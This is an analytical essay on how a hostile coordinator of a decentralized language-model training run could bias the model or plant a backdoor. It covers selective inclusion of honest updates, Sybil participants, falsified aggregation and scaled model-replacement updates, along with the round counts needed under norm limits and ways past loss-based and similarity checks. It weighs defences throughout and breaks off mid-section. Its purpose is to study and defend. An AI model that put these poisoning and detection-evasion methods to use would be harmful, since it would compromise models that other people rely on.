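# What a malicious or compromised coordinator can do in a decentralized training run

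## How a decentralized training run works and what the coordinator controls

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines that belong to different people and exchange their results over the ordinary internet. Companies normally train large language models (the kind behind chatbots) inside a single data centre, where thousands of chips share results at every step over very fast links. In a decentralized run, a changing group of volunteers or paid contributors supplies the chips. The appeal is partly financial and partly political, since many supporters want capable models that no single company controls.

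A language model is, in practice, a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. The loss measures how wrong its predictions are. In a decentralized run, each participant, an independently owned machine or cluster, does some of this adjusting alone, and the group then merges the results. The coordinator keeps the participants in step. It can be the run's organizer, the organizer's servers, a lead validator (a machine that scores the participants' work) or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), together with the people who hold the keys to these. The coordinator decides whose work counts, what data each machine gets, which code runs and which copy of the model is official.

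The engineers who built the runs below aimed most of their checks at participants, who might send junk and still get paid, and mostly trusted the coordinator. But a hostile coordinator could influence every participant's contribution, rather than just one, and use that position to change what the finished model does.

### One round of training

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what was, by their account, the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. At least 70 participants trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in tokens and divides its work among separate projects called subnets. One round went like this:

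1. Every participant starts from the same copy of the model. Someone who took part in the previous round already has it; a newcomer first downloads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy.
2. Each participant trains on its shard, the part of the training data that it has to use. In one round that meant 30 training steps, each on 192 stretches of text of 2,048 tokens, so about 11.8 million tokens in a window of 20 minutes.
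3. The participant subtracts its new parameters from those it began with. The difference is its update (the papers say "pseudo-gradient"). It compresses the update and uploads it to its own storage bucket, a folder at the cloud company Cloudflare that the other participants can read.
4. A validator scores updates and names the ones that count, up to a maximum of 20.
5. Every participant downloads the named updates, averages them and applies the average to its copy of the model. This is aggregation, and its result is the model with which the next round begins.

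The exchange of updates took about 70 seconds, so a round lasted a little over 21 minutes. In words, the new model equals the old model minus the step size times the mean of the selected updates. In symbols:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i \in S_t} u_i$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the old model, all 72 billion parameters, at the start of round $t$, and $\theta_{t+1}$ is the new one. $S_t$ is the set of participants whose updates the validator selected, and $n_t$ is the size of that set. The update of participant $i$ is $u_i = \theta_t - \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is that participant's model after training. The update points from the trained model back to the old one, so the formula subtracts it. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the shared model moves in the direction the participants found. If $\alpha$ is 1, and leaving compression aside, the new model is the average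 of the selected participants' models.

If a parameter stands at 0.800 and 17 selected participants all send an update of 0.010 for it, the mean is 0.010 and the parameter moves to 0.790. If one of the 17 sends 0.180 instead, the mean doubles to 0.020 and the parameter moves to 0.780. That participant has moved the parameter slightly further than the other 16 together. To guard against this, Covenant-72B's software rescales each update relative to the median size before averaging.

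The formula also shows roughly what a coordinator can influence. Selection determines $S_t$, and the data and code shape every $u_i$. Whoever computes the average could report a false mean, whoever distributes checkpoints could replace $\theta_t$, and somebody has to choose $\alpha$.

Real updates are less exact than the formula suggests. In Covenant-72B, each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at two bits each, and stored what it left out so that it could add most of it to the next update. This cut traffic more than 146-fold. Because each upload also depends on leftovers from earlier rounds that only the participant holds, an outsider with the right checkpoint and the right shard could not reproduce it exactly.

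### Who holds the powers in three real runs

In Covenant-72B, the coordinator chose whose updates to use, and the participants averaged them. Everyone could read the same storage buckets, so any participant could redo the average and check it. Contesting the choice of updates was much harder. The validator used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which mainly tests whether an update lowers the loss on samples of training text. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) explains how Gauntlet kept participants in line during an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Participants could rewrite their own software, but each sent in a few of its model's parameters every round, and the validator marked down anyone whose model had drifted more than about three update steps from the validator's copy. A participant who disputed the list and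 averaged a different set of updates would drift in this way and lose pay.

Several validators score participants on Bittensor, and the network combines their scores to set the pay. But the 2025 system relied on a single validator for the list of names and the location of the official checkpoint. This was the validator with the highest stake, meaning the tokens a validator puts at risk as a pledge of good conduct. Lidin and colleagues called the reliance on one validator a simplification that later versions could remove. Their 2026 paper still refers to "the validator" in the singular.

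The organizer, a company called Covenant AI, kept other powers. It prepared the text in advance and hosted the shards. When fewer participants turned up than the schedule needed, the team held the learning rate (which governs the size of each local training step) flat for 13,500 steps. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, the team cut $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65. It also carried out the last stage offline, teaching the model to hold a conversation. These look like ordinary engineering decisions, but they show that one party could change the run while it was under way.

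The run was "permissionless", meaning anyone could join without approval, but the organizer expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, put the number of participants at about 20, which fits the cap on selected updates. The figure of 70 counts everyone who contributed at any point. So perhaps two dozen parties at a time were in a position to notice anything wrong.

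Psyche, a system from the AI company Nous Research, gives its coordinator less to do. *Democratizing AI*, the company's paper, describes a smart contract on the Solana blockchain that keeps the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next. The contract also supplies a random seed, which the participants' software uses to work out who trains on which data. The same source of randomness determines which participants serve as witnesses, who confirm that the others shared their results. Participants send updates directly to each other, and each one applies them to its own copy of the model. No validator ranks updates by quality, but the contract drops a participant once enough others report that it has stopped responding. After each epoch (a block of training steps, 500 in the paper's example), some participants upload a checkpoint to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models,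 and register its address with the contract. Newcomers can use that checkpoint or collect the parameters piece by piece from other participants.

Psyche's automated coordination removes some of the coordinator's powers but leaves others. The training data can come from a server, and whoever runs that server controls what it sends. On Solana, whoever deploys a contract can keep a key that lets them replace its code, and Nous Research does not name the holder of such a key for Psyche. Admission can also be controlled. Psyche's first large run, a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience, admitted only approved participants, whereas Covenant-72B had open participation but a powerful validator. Lidin and colleagues described Consilience as ongoing in March 2026, and the checkpoint they tested from its first run had seen 1.2 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens that Nous Research had planned.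 Nous Research calls practical verification of participants' work an open problem.

INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, leaves the most power with the coordinator. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts maths and coding problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that earned a reward. Outside participants produced only the attempts, by running a 32-billion-parameter model on their own chips and sending in its output (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). A trusted validator recomputed part of this output to check that each participant had used the right model. The organizer's own training machines then calculated the change to the parameters and sent out the new version through relay servers. Participants did not submit updates in the sense of the formula above or take part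 in the averaging.

Participants had some protection. A fixed rule (the participant's address times the step number, plus the number of its submissions) determined which problems each participant received, and anyone could recalculate the result. Each machine also computed a fingerprint of the model it had downloaded and compared it with a reference fingerprint from the trainers. This check catches a damaged file but not a bad model from the trainers, because they made both the model and the reference fingerprint.

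Jaghouar and colleagues also decided against letting participants pass the model among themselves, since this would expose their internet addresses and invite attacks. That reasoning is sound, but participants who cannot see each other will find it harder to check whether they all received the same model. Sending different versions to different participants is called equivocation, and comparing copies is the obvious way to detect it. The INTELLECT-2 run is finished, and Prime Intellect published the model, code and data in May 2025.

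| Power | Covenant-72B | Psyche | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting participants | Open to anyone with the hardware | Organizer's approved list (Consilience run) | Open, after a signed invitation from the organizer's server |
| Deciding whose work counts | Validator | No ranking; the contract drops unresponsive participants | Organizer's validator |
| Changing the model | Every participant, from the same list | Every participant | Organizer's trainers |
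| Supplying data | Organizer hosts the shards | Contract supplies the seed; a data server or local copies supply the text | Fixed rule picks the problems from the organizer's set |
| Naming the official copy | Validator with the highest stake (2025 design) | Participants upload it and register the address | Organizer's trainers, through relay servers |

### Malicious and compromised coordinators

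A malicious organizer intends harm from the start, while a compromised one is honest but someone else can use its powers. Either could do the same damage to the model, but a malicious organizer is probably much harder to detect. It holds every power at once and can design the run to leave few records. It can also explain away anything odd, because participants would go to it with their questions. An intruder usually has only the access that one key or account gives, perhaps for a short time, and the organizer's honest staff have their own logs and good reason to investigate.

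The designs above suggest several ways in:

- An insider already has legitimate access. At Prime Intellect, someone with control of the training machines could have altered the model directly. At Covenant AI, someone who prepared the shards or ran the last stage of training would have had an opening of a different kind.
- A thief could steal a key. With the lead validator's key an attacker can publish the list of selected participants in the validator's name. With a release key, or the password to the account that publishes the software or the finished model, the attacker can replace what everyone downloads.
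- A buyer could acquire stake. Where the validator with the highest stake leads the run, that position belongs to whoever can pay for it, and the purchase breaks no rule of the network.
- Storage credentials open another door. On Bittensor the participants publish keys that let anyone read their buckets, which is harmless by design. A key that lets its holder write to a bucket would let an intruder replace updates, and the key to the organizer's own storage would let one replace training data.
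- The authority to upgrade a contract or a network stands above the other powers, since its holder can rewrite the rules by which everything else runs. Participants who have studied the old code learn nothing about the new code until they read it.

Bittensor has considered making influence slower to buy. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the vendor BlockEden.xyz, describes an April 2026 proposal under which subnet owners would lock up tokens for months or years. Votes and ownership would depend on the amount locked, and would fade over 30-day intervals unless the owner topped it up. This would make it more expensive to gain influence quickly. But it might suit a patient attacker with money, and BlockEden.xyz concedes that it would concentrate power among those who lock tokens for longest.

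### The dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor

Control of a run can be unclear even when nobody has stolen anything. On 9 April 2026, about a month after the Covenant-72B paper, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. In *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the cryptocurrency news outlet The Block reports, in its own description of the background, that three people manage the multisig for network upgrades, a digital lock that opens only with signatures from several key-holders. It also reports that Bittensor presented this arrangement to its community as distributed governance.

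Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three and pushed out changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of suspending emissions (the flow of new tokens that pays a subnet's contributors), removing Covenant AI's power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure, and timing token sales to cause harm.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves answered the four points the next day. He said he could not suspend emissions. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, and said Dare had been removing honest criticism. He said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant, and put his token sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He did not respond to the claim about the multisig,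 which is the one that matters for the safety of a training run. *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, from the German outlet BTC-ECHO, noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. None of the four points concerned the parameters of Covenant-72B, and neither report mentions any tampering with the model.

Steeves said in his defence that his sales had changed the subnets' emissions in the way that all buying and selling on Bittensor does. Even if his defence is entirely true, a large holder can cut the pay of a run's participants by ordinary trading, with no special privilege, and participants who earn less may leave. This gave Steeves a weak form of control over who takes part, which nobody in the run had granted him.

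The aftermath did little to clarify the question of control. BlockEden.xyz wrote in April that community members had restarted Bittensor's Subnet 3, where Covenant-72B had run, from the public code "without a central operator". TAO Daily, a site for Bittensor enthusiasts, instead credited Steeves with a complete rebuild in *teutonic is live*. The second account fits the later record better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with the subnet's new model in August 2026, lists Steeves as first author of the technical report. This shows that he had a leading part in the new run, but it does not confirm what Dare said about the old one.

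Subnet 3 no longer averages updates. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, participants took the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the resulting model. An evaluator compared the two models' losses on the same text and replaced the current best if the new model was better by a set margin, which happened in 203 of 2,163 contests. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, although the plan in April was for a trillion. The coordinator still sets the test, and it adjusted the mixture of 12 datasets during the competition. Dendrite Holdings has not documented which datasets these were.

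### What an attacker might want

A coordinator's crudest aim would be to ruin the run, which it could do by letting destructive updates through. The loss would jump, probably within a few rounds. Participants would see the jump because they measure the loss as they train, and the organizer could go back to an earlier checkpoint. A rival who had stolen a key might still think this worth doing, but a malicious organizer would have little reason to, since it can stop the run itself.

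An attacker could instead bias the model so that it favours a product or a political view, or writes slightly worse code for everyone. Such a bias shows up on ordinary questions, so anyone with the finished model can look for it. Proving intent is harder, because every choice of training text biases a model in some way, and an organizer accused of bias can usually say that it just preferred that data.

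A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might write sound code until it meets a certain phrase, and then insert a security hole. This is the hardest of the three aims to notice, because the usual checks measure behaviour on inputs without the trigger. Gauntlet compares the loss on samples of training text before and after an update. If those samples don't contain the trigger, a change that affects only triggered inputs barely moves the score. The same is true of benchmark tests of the finished model. Finding the trigger by brute force is hopeless because Covenant-72B's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, which allows about $10^{27}$ possible triggers of just five tokens. Cleverer searches exist, though, and an attacker may choose a trigger carelessly. A backdoor also gives the attacker something of lasting use, especially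 if the model is free to download and other people build products on it.

To get into the parameters, the backdoor still has to overcome the effect of everyone else's updates under the formula. How hard that is depends partly on each update's share of the mean. Suppose a run has 24 active participants and the coordinator counts 17 of them in each round, all with equal weight and with $\alpha$ at 1. These figures are close to the averages in Covenant-72B, where 24.4 participants were active and 16.9 contributed per round. Each selected update then makes up one seventeenth of the mean, or 5.9%. The other seven participants train for 20 minutes, and the coordinator discards their work. In Covenant-72B, an honest validator excluded seven or eight participants in a typical round. The cap of 20 cannot explain all of these exclusions, because the average number of contributors was well below it.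 Lidin and colleagues attribute them to failed checks and poor updates.

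## Choosing whose updates count

A coordinator that picks 17 updates out of 24 can influence the model without forging anything. Even if every update it accepts is honest work, its choice affects which way the average moves. Its influence depends on how much judgement Gauntlet's selection rules leave to the coordinator.

### How Gauntlet picks updates

In the design that Lidin and colleagues published in 2025, the validator does four things in each round:

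1. It runs fast checks on a large group of participants. Did the update arrive within a short upload window? Does it have the right format? Does the participant's model still match the validator's? Each failed round cuts the participant's score by a quarter, so five in a row would leave about 24% of it.
2. It tests a few updates more thoroughly. The validator picks participants at random (five per round in 2025) and measures its own model's loss on a random sample of training text. Then it applies one participant's update and measures the loss again.
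3. It ranks the participants it has just tested and adjusts their long-term ratings. For this it uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which raises or lowers a player's rating after each match.
4. It combines each rating with the results of the fast checks and of a separate check that the participant trained on its assigned data. The highest scorers form the top group, which had 15 members in 2025 and up to 20 in Covenant-72B. Their updates get equal weight in the average, and all other updates get none.

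The score in the loss test is the amount by which the loss falls:

$$\text{score}_i = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta u_i, D)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the sample of text, $\theta_t$ is the current model and $u_i$ is the update of participant $i$. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. The number $\beta$ sets how far the validator moves the model for the test. It is smaller than the step size used to apply the real average, because a single update is noisier than the mean of many and a full step often raised the loss.

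Even so, single scores are unreliable. Lidin and colleagues found that a participant working in the same way could score very differently in two consecutive rounds. The ranking within a round was more informative, since participants who had processed more text tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore keeps a running rating. But with five tests a round and 15 updates in the average, it chose at least ten of those updates based on their senders' past results.

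In 2025, the validator with the highest stake drew up the list of participants whose updates counted, and a single validator probably did so for Covenant-72B too. Lidin and colleagues do not explain how the network chose that validator or report any move to share the job. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to Subnet 3 under its earlier name, says that several "validators" choose the top 15. But the guide covers the 1.2-billion-parameter run, for which the developers described only one validator making the list. It also acknowledges that some governance was still centralized.

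### Steering with honest updates

Every update moves the model slightly in many directions at once. A coordinator could secretly pick one direction $v$, perhaps one that makes a certain output more likely after a trigger, and measure how far each update $u_i$ moves the model along it. This distance, the update's leaning, is $a_i = -u_i \cdot v$. The formula has a minus sign because updates point from the trained model back to the old one.

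Honest participants train on different text, so their leanings differ by chance. Suppose the leanings of 24 participants are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The coordinator drops the seven lowest, which add up to about $-7.95s$ on average. Since all 24 add up to zero on average, the remaining 17 add up to about $+7.95s$, or $0.47s$ each. With a step size of 1, the model therefore moves an extra $0.47s$ in the secret direction that round.

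A random choice of 17 would also miss the average of all 24, but usually by much less:

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{17}-\tfrac{1}{24}} \approx 0.13s$$

The coordinator can get a larger shift by keeping fewer updates, though participants would see the shorter list.

| Updates kept, out of 24 | Average shift if the coordinator keeps the highest leanings | Typical scatter if it chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
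| 20 | 0.29s | 0.09s |
| 17 | 0.47s | 0.13s |
| 12 | 0.77s | 0.20s |

The gap widens over many rounds. After 100 rounds, deliberate shifts add up to $47s$ because they all go in the same direction, while chance deviations go in both directions and partly cancel, typically leaving about $1.3s$. At Covenant-72B's pace, 100 rounds take about a day and a half.

Covenant-72B's safeguards would not stop this. Rescaling would not help, because the chosen updates are all of ordinary size. Rejected work would not be sent again later either, because under the published formula a participant subtracts whatever it sent from its stored leftovers, even if the validator doesn't use it.

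All of this is arithmetic rather than an experimental result. In 2025, Lidin and colleagues simulated Gauntlet's ratings for participants that fell behind or trained on extra data, but they did not report a test with a dishonest validator.

The calculation could also overstate the danger. Honest updates trained on ordinary web text may hardly differ in the direction that a backdoor needs, which would make both $s$ and $0.47s$ tiny. The useful direction also changes as the model changes, so shifts from early rounds may help little later. And if the drift makes ordinary text harder to predict, honest updates will start to push the other way, and the drift will stop once their average push reaches $0.47s$ per round.

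A backdoor would meet less of this resistance than a general bias, because its behaviour stays hidden on ordinary text. But for the same reason, honest updates probably contain little that helps to build it, so selection alone looks like a weak way to plant a specific backdoor. Using selection to create a mild general bias or to support another attack seems more feasible.

Anyone who knew the secret direction could spot the steering quickly, since a shift of $0.47s$ is 3.6 times the usual scatter, but it is much harder to spot without knowing the direction. If honest updates vary independently and equally along 10,000 directions, a random choice of 17 updates moves the average by about $13s$ in total, spread across all those directions. Steering along one direction raises this total by less than a tenth of a percent. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, so a coordinator would have many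 directions in which to hide the steering.

An observer who had saved every update, used and unused, could do better by adding up, over many rounds, the difference between the average of the chosen updates and the average of all submissions. Deliberate bias would make this sum grow steadily, but so would honest selection, because Gauntlet favours updates that lower the loss and these presumably have something in common. The observer would still have to work out which of the two had caused the growth.

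### Ordinary rejections as cover

About 31% of the updates participants submitted in Covenant-72B went unused. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more participants active than the run needed on average, so that they could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. The team gives only general reasons for the rejections, such as suspected copying.

A validator does need to reject some work. Learn Bittensor says that one Christmas Day somebody disrupted the whole subnet by sending updates with very large values, and that the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. The guide also claims that AI training tolerates only about 5% to 7.5% bad contributions, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. After an incident like the Christmas one, a coordinator that rejects nearly a third of submissions may just seem careful.

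Still, the coordinator has less cover for biased rejections than the 31% rejection rate suggests. Some of the rejected updates really are bad, and accepting them so that it could reject others instead would slow training. If four of the seven rejections in a round are unavoidable, the coordinator can choose only three freely. Dropping the three updates with the lowest leanings from 20 good ones shifts the average leaning by about $0.26s$, a little over half the earlier figure.

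The pattern of rejections could also look odd. Gauntlet's running ratings should keep many of the same participants on the list from one round to the next. If leanings vary at random, a coordinator that selects by leaning will drop different participants each time. Nobody would be singled out, which would keep complaints down, but the list would change faster than it would if the coordinator followed the ratings. Participants receive the list every round, so they could keep copies and check for this.

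The scores also make it harder for the coordinator to hide that it has left someone off the list. In the 2025 design, the validator published each participant's share of the pay on the blockchain, and the list was supposed to contain the participants with the highest shares. If a high scorer were missing, the list would contradict the published shares. To avoid this, the coordinator would also have to lower that participant's score, which would reduce their pay.

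A lower score can cut a participant's pay steeply. The 2025 formula divides pay in proportion to the square of each participant's margin over the lowest score, so halving that margin cuts the participant's weight to a quarter. Other validators' scores also count towards the final pay, which limits the loss. But anyone who supplies eight B200 chips has large bills, and a few weeks of poor scores might make them leave. The subnet also deregistered weak participants, including, according to Learn Bittensor, those who ran the standard software without improving it.

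Each time a participant leaves, a place opens for someone new. Lidin and colleagues credit the reward scheme with drawing in replacements quickly. A coordinator that had caused the departure would be the first to know of the opening and could fill it with a Sybil participant, one of several identities that a single party controls.

Lidin and colleagues squared the scores partly to prevent people from registering many identities. They wanted someone with ten chips to run one strong participant rather than ten weak ones. This works on people who want money, but an attacker who wants influence has the opposite incentive, because every selected update counts equally. Five identities among 17 selected participants control 29% of the average. If the coordinator itself writes the scores, its Sybil participants don't need to submit good updates to be selected.

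### Checking the coordinator's choices

The obvious check is to repeat the loss test on the updates. The storage buckets are open, so anyone who saves the updates and the model from each round can do this. It takes far less computing than training, although the machine has to hold a 72-billion-parameter model. If rejected updates repeatedly score better than accepted ones, something is wrong with the selection.

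But a second scorer will rarely get exactly the same scores, because they depend on the sample of text and on $\beta$. The list also depends on ratings built up over many earlier rounds. One good score for a rejected update proves little when scores vary so much. Re-scoring can catch a coordinator that prefers bad updates to good ones, but not one that chooses among updates of nearly equal quality, which is all a coordinator needs to do to steer training with honest updates.

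Publishing the validator's random choices would narrow the gap, because outsiders could then test the same participants on the same text and recalculate the ratings from the beginning. But participants who know in advance when the validator will test them can save their effort for those rounds. And if the validator draws its random numbers in private, it can redraw until it gets a favorable ranking and publish only the last draw. The numbers should therefore come from a source that nobody controls, and only after uploads have closed.

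Subnet 3 now does something like this for whole models. According to Dendrite Holdings, the current mixture of datasets and the hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the blockchain block containing a submission together determine which texts the evaluator uses. The evaluator tests the submitted model and the current one on the same texts, 10,000 of them according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*. It then resamples the results 10,000 times to get a cautious estimate of the improvement, and the new model wins only if this estimate exceeds 0.0015.

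This leaves little room for judgement once a contest has started. But the organizers still choose which texts go into the pool, and outsiders can't redo the contests unless the datasets are documented. Each decision also matters more than under averaging, because the winner's model replaces the old one entirely, so no other updates would dilute a backdoor in it.

Several validators with tokens at stake would provide a different kind of check. Bittensor already combines their scores to set pay, and it can penalize validators for dishonesty. If it also combined the scores to make the list, a thief with one validator's key could no longer decide the list alone. But one owner can run several validators, and a penalty requires proof of dishonesty, which biased choices among similar updates rarely provide.

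The validators also share a set of rules. According to *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms*, part of Bittensor's documentation, a subnet's owner defines the task and implements the mechanism that rewards participants for it. If the owner writes biased rules, independent validators that follow them faithfully will agree on a biased result. Adding validators therefore protects more against a stolen key or a rogue validator than against a malicious organizer.

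### Letting chance choose

A more radical option is to take the choice away from the coordinator. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does this for federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model on their owners' private data. A server typically picks a few hundred devices per round from a huge population. If it picks mostly devices it secretly controls, it can undo the encryption that hides the honest devices' updates.

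In Lotto, each device computes for itself whether to take part. It feeds the round number and its own secret key into a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number and a proof that it is correct. The device volunteers if its number falls below a public threshold. Nobody else can predict the number, and the device can't change it. The other participants check the proofs, sign the list they received and compare signatures, so the server can't show different lists to different devices.

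To make sure it gets enough devices, Lotto sets the threshold so that about 1.3 times as many volunteer as it needs. The server is supposed to remove the surplus at random, but a dishonest server could remove only honest devices. On average, this raises the share of dishonest participants to at most about 1.3 times their share of the population.

Lotto protects well when the population is large. Jiang and colleagues consider a server that needs 200 devices from a population of 200,000, of which 1,000 are dishonest. A server free to choose could pick only dishonest devices. Under Lotto, the chance that dishonest devices make up even 5% of those chosen is about one in eight million.

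In a run the size of Covenant-72B, the same rules would achieve much less. To get 17 participants out of 24, the threshold would give each a 92% chance of volunteering. About 22 would volunteer, and the coordinator would remove five. If it removed the five volunteers with the lowest leanings, it would still shift the average by about $0.37s$, compared with $0.47s$ if it had a free choice. A rule that kept the 17 volunteers with the lowest random numbers would stop the coordinator from choosing whom to remove. It could then exclude someone only by falsely claiming that their message never arrived, and timestamps on the public storage buckets could show that the claim was false.

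Random selection also ignores quality, which Gauntlet is designed to select for. Jiang and colleagues offer a compromise in which the server first excludes the worst devices and Lotto draws from the rest. They calculate that if 5% of devices are dishonest and the server may exclude up to 75% of the population, the dishonest share of the remainder can't exceed 20%. But a coordinator that may exclude the seven participants it calls the worst out of 24 is as free to choose whose updates count as it was before.

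Jiang and colleagues designed Lotto to protect privacy, not to prevent steering, and they assume that a server has no reason to damage a model it is paying to train. That assumption fails for a coordinator that wants the model to work well but also contain a backdoor. Lotto keeps the share of Sybil participants in the chosen group close to their share of the population, but it does not remove them, and it relies on identity checks to make fake devices expensive. A run that anyone can join without approval has no such checks.

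Jiang and colleagues also point out that a system with only tens or hundreds of devices does not need selection, since they can all take part. A run with 24 participants could follow this advice and average every update that passes a fixed set of public tests, so the coordinator would not choose which participants to include. But the run would have to accept mediocre updates along with good ones, and every Sybil participant that passed the tests would get a full share of the average.

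## Falsifying the aggregation and adding the coordinator's own updates

A coordinator that only chooses among honest updates is limited to the changes other people made. To plant a specific backdoor, it would have to add a change of its own, and how hard that is depends mainly on who computes the average.

### Who computes the average

In most federated learning, a server averages the updates and sends out the new model. Each device sees its own update and the result but not the other updates, so it can't repeat the calculation. A dishonest server can work out the honest average and then add any change it likes, shown here as $\delta$:

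$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i \in S_t} u_i + \delta$$

Adding participants does not shrink $\delta$, because $\delta$ is not part of the average. The server can add it all in one round or spread it over hundreds. INTELLECT-2's organizer was in the same position, since its own machines computed every parameter update.

Privacy protection can make a falsified sum harder to notice. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so nobody can check the sum against the individual updates. Some versions add a proof that the sum is correct. But *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) points out that such a proof is meaningless if the server alone then applies the sum to the model.

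In Covenant-72B the participants averaged the updates and applied the result themselves, so the coordinator had no sum to falsify. If the validator had secretly added $\delta$ to its own copy of the model, all the participants who had followed the published list would have appeared out of sync with the validator at the same moment and by about the same amount. Any two of them could have compared their copies and found that they matched. The altered copy could have reached only newcomers who downloaded it as a checkpoint.

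In a run like this, a coordinator that wants to add a change has to submit it as an update from a participant it controls. The update then sits in a public storage bucket, and every participant divides and rescales it like any other update.

### Replacing the model with a single update

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed how much one participant could achieve when nothing limited the size of an update. The attacker was an ordinary participant with no control over the averaging. It trained a model $X$ that performed the normal task well but contained a backdoor, and aimed to make the average equal $X$.

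The averaging rule shows what the attacker has to send. Suppose a run averages $R$ updates with a step size of 1, and $u_a$ is the attacker's update. The new model equals $X$ if

$$\frac{1}{R}\Big(u_a + \sum_{\text{others}} u_i\Big) = \theta_t - X$$

which gives

$$u_a = R\,(\theta_t - X) - \sum_{\text{others}} u_i$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the last sum matters little and $u_a$ is roughly $R$ times the change the attacker wants. To lower a parameter by 0.01 when the average includes 20 updates, the attacker needs an update of 0.20, because averaging divides it by 20. A step size $\alpha$ below 1 raises the factor from $R$ to $R/\alpha$. With 20 updates and the step size of 0.65 that Covenant-72B used late in its run, the factor would be about 31.

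Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on a small image classifier and on a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. A single attacker, selected in a single round, brought the model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction run with 80,000 participants, eight attackers reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. It took 400 attackers to reach the same accuracy when they could only poison their own training data.

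A coordinator would have two advantages over this attacker. It can select its own participant immediately, whereas the attacker had to wait for the server in these experiments to select it at random. The exact version of the attack also requires subtracting everyone else's updates, which an ordinary participant doesn't know when it uploads. A coordinator that enforces the deadline could let its own participant upload last, after seeing the other updates. Anyone who checked the storage service's timestamps would see that the upload was late.

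### What size limits do

In 2025, Lidin and colleagues warned that one enormous update could disrupt the average before the validator lowered its sender's score. Their software therefore divided each update by its norm, a measure of its size, so that every participant contributed equally. After averaging, it kept only the sign of each value and moved each parameter up or down by the same fixed step. An attacker could change a parameter's movement only if its contribution flipped the sign of the average.

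Covenant-72B's published formula has no such sign step, but its rescaling would have shrunk an update 20 times the normal size to about normal before averaging.

A limit like this means that the attacker has to push slowly. Take the normal size of an update as 1. If the attacker wants a change of size $d$ and controls $k$ of the $R$ selected participants, and all of their updates point straight at the target, each round moves the model by $\alpha k/R$. The attack then needs at least

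$$\frac{d \cdot R}{\alpha \cdot k}$$

rounds. With 20 updates in the average, a step size of 1 and a target change twice the normal update size, one controlled participant needs at least 40 rounds and five need 8. At Covenant-72B's pace, that is about 14 hours for one participant and just under three hours for five. The team changed the step size after about 110,000 local training steps, or some 3,700 rounds, so even the slower attack would occupy only about 1% of the run.

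The target of twice the normal size is an assumption, and a real backdoor might need a much smaller or larger change. The calculation also ignores the honest updates, which may gradually undo the attacker's work. If they undo a fixed share of the accumulated change in every round, the numbers look like this:

| Controlled participants, out of 20 | Nothing undone | 1% undone per round | 5% undone per round |
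|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 rounds | 51 rounds | Never; stalls at half the target |
| 5 | 8 rounds | 9 rounds | 10 rounds |
| 10 | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 5 rounds |

A lone malicious participant can stop making progress if honest training erases its work quickly enough. The same rate of erasure barely affects five such participants, so an attacker gains more from adding identities than from continuing the attack for longer.

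Compression slows the attack further if the change is spread thinly over the whole model. Each Covenant-72B update carried only 64 of every 4,096 values, so in 40 rounds a single participant could change at most 2,560 of every 4,096, or 62.5%.

An update that went entirely towards a backdoor would also look odd, because it would do little to reduce the loss on ordinary text, and five such updates would resemble each other far more than honest ones do. Anyone could check this because the buckets are open. But an attacker could mix ordinary training into each update, though this would slow the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained malicious models to evade detection while performing the backdoor task, and these got past detectors that measured the cosine similarity between a submitted model and the shared one. Passing a similarity test is therefore weak evidence on its own that an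 update is clean.

### Slow injection into language models

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested a gradual attack on a 1-billion-parameter language model. Unlike in Covenant-72B, four machines each held a quarter of the model and passed intermediate results along a chain. The attacker held the second quarter, so it saw neither the prompts nor the finished text.

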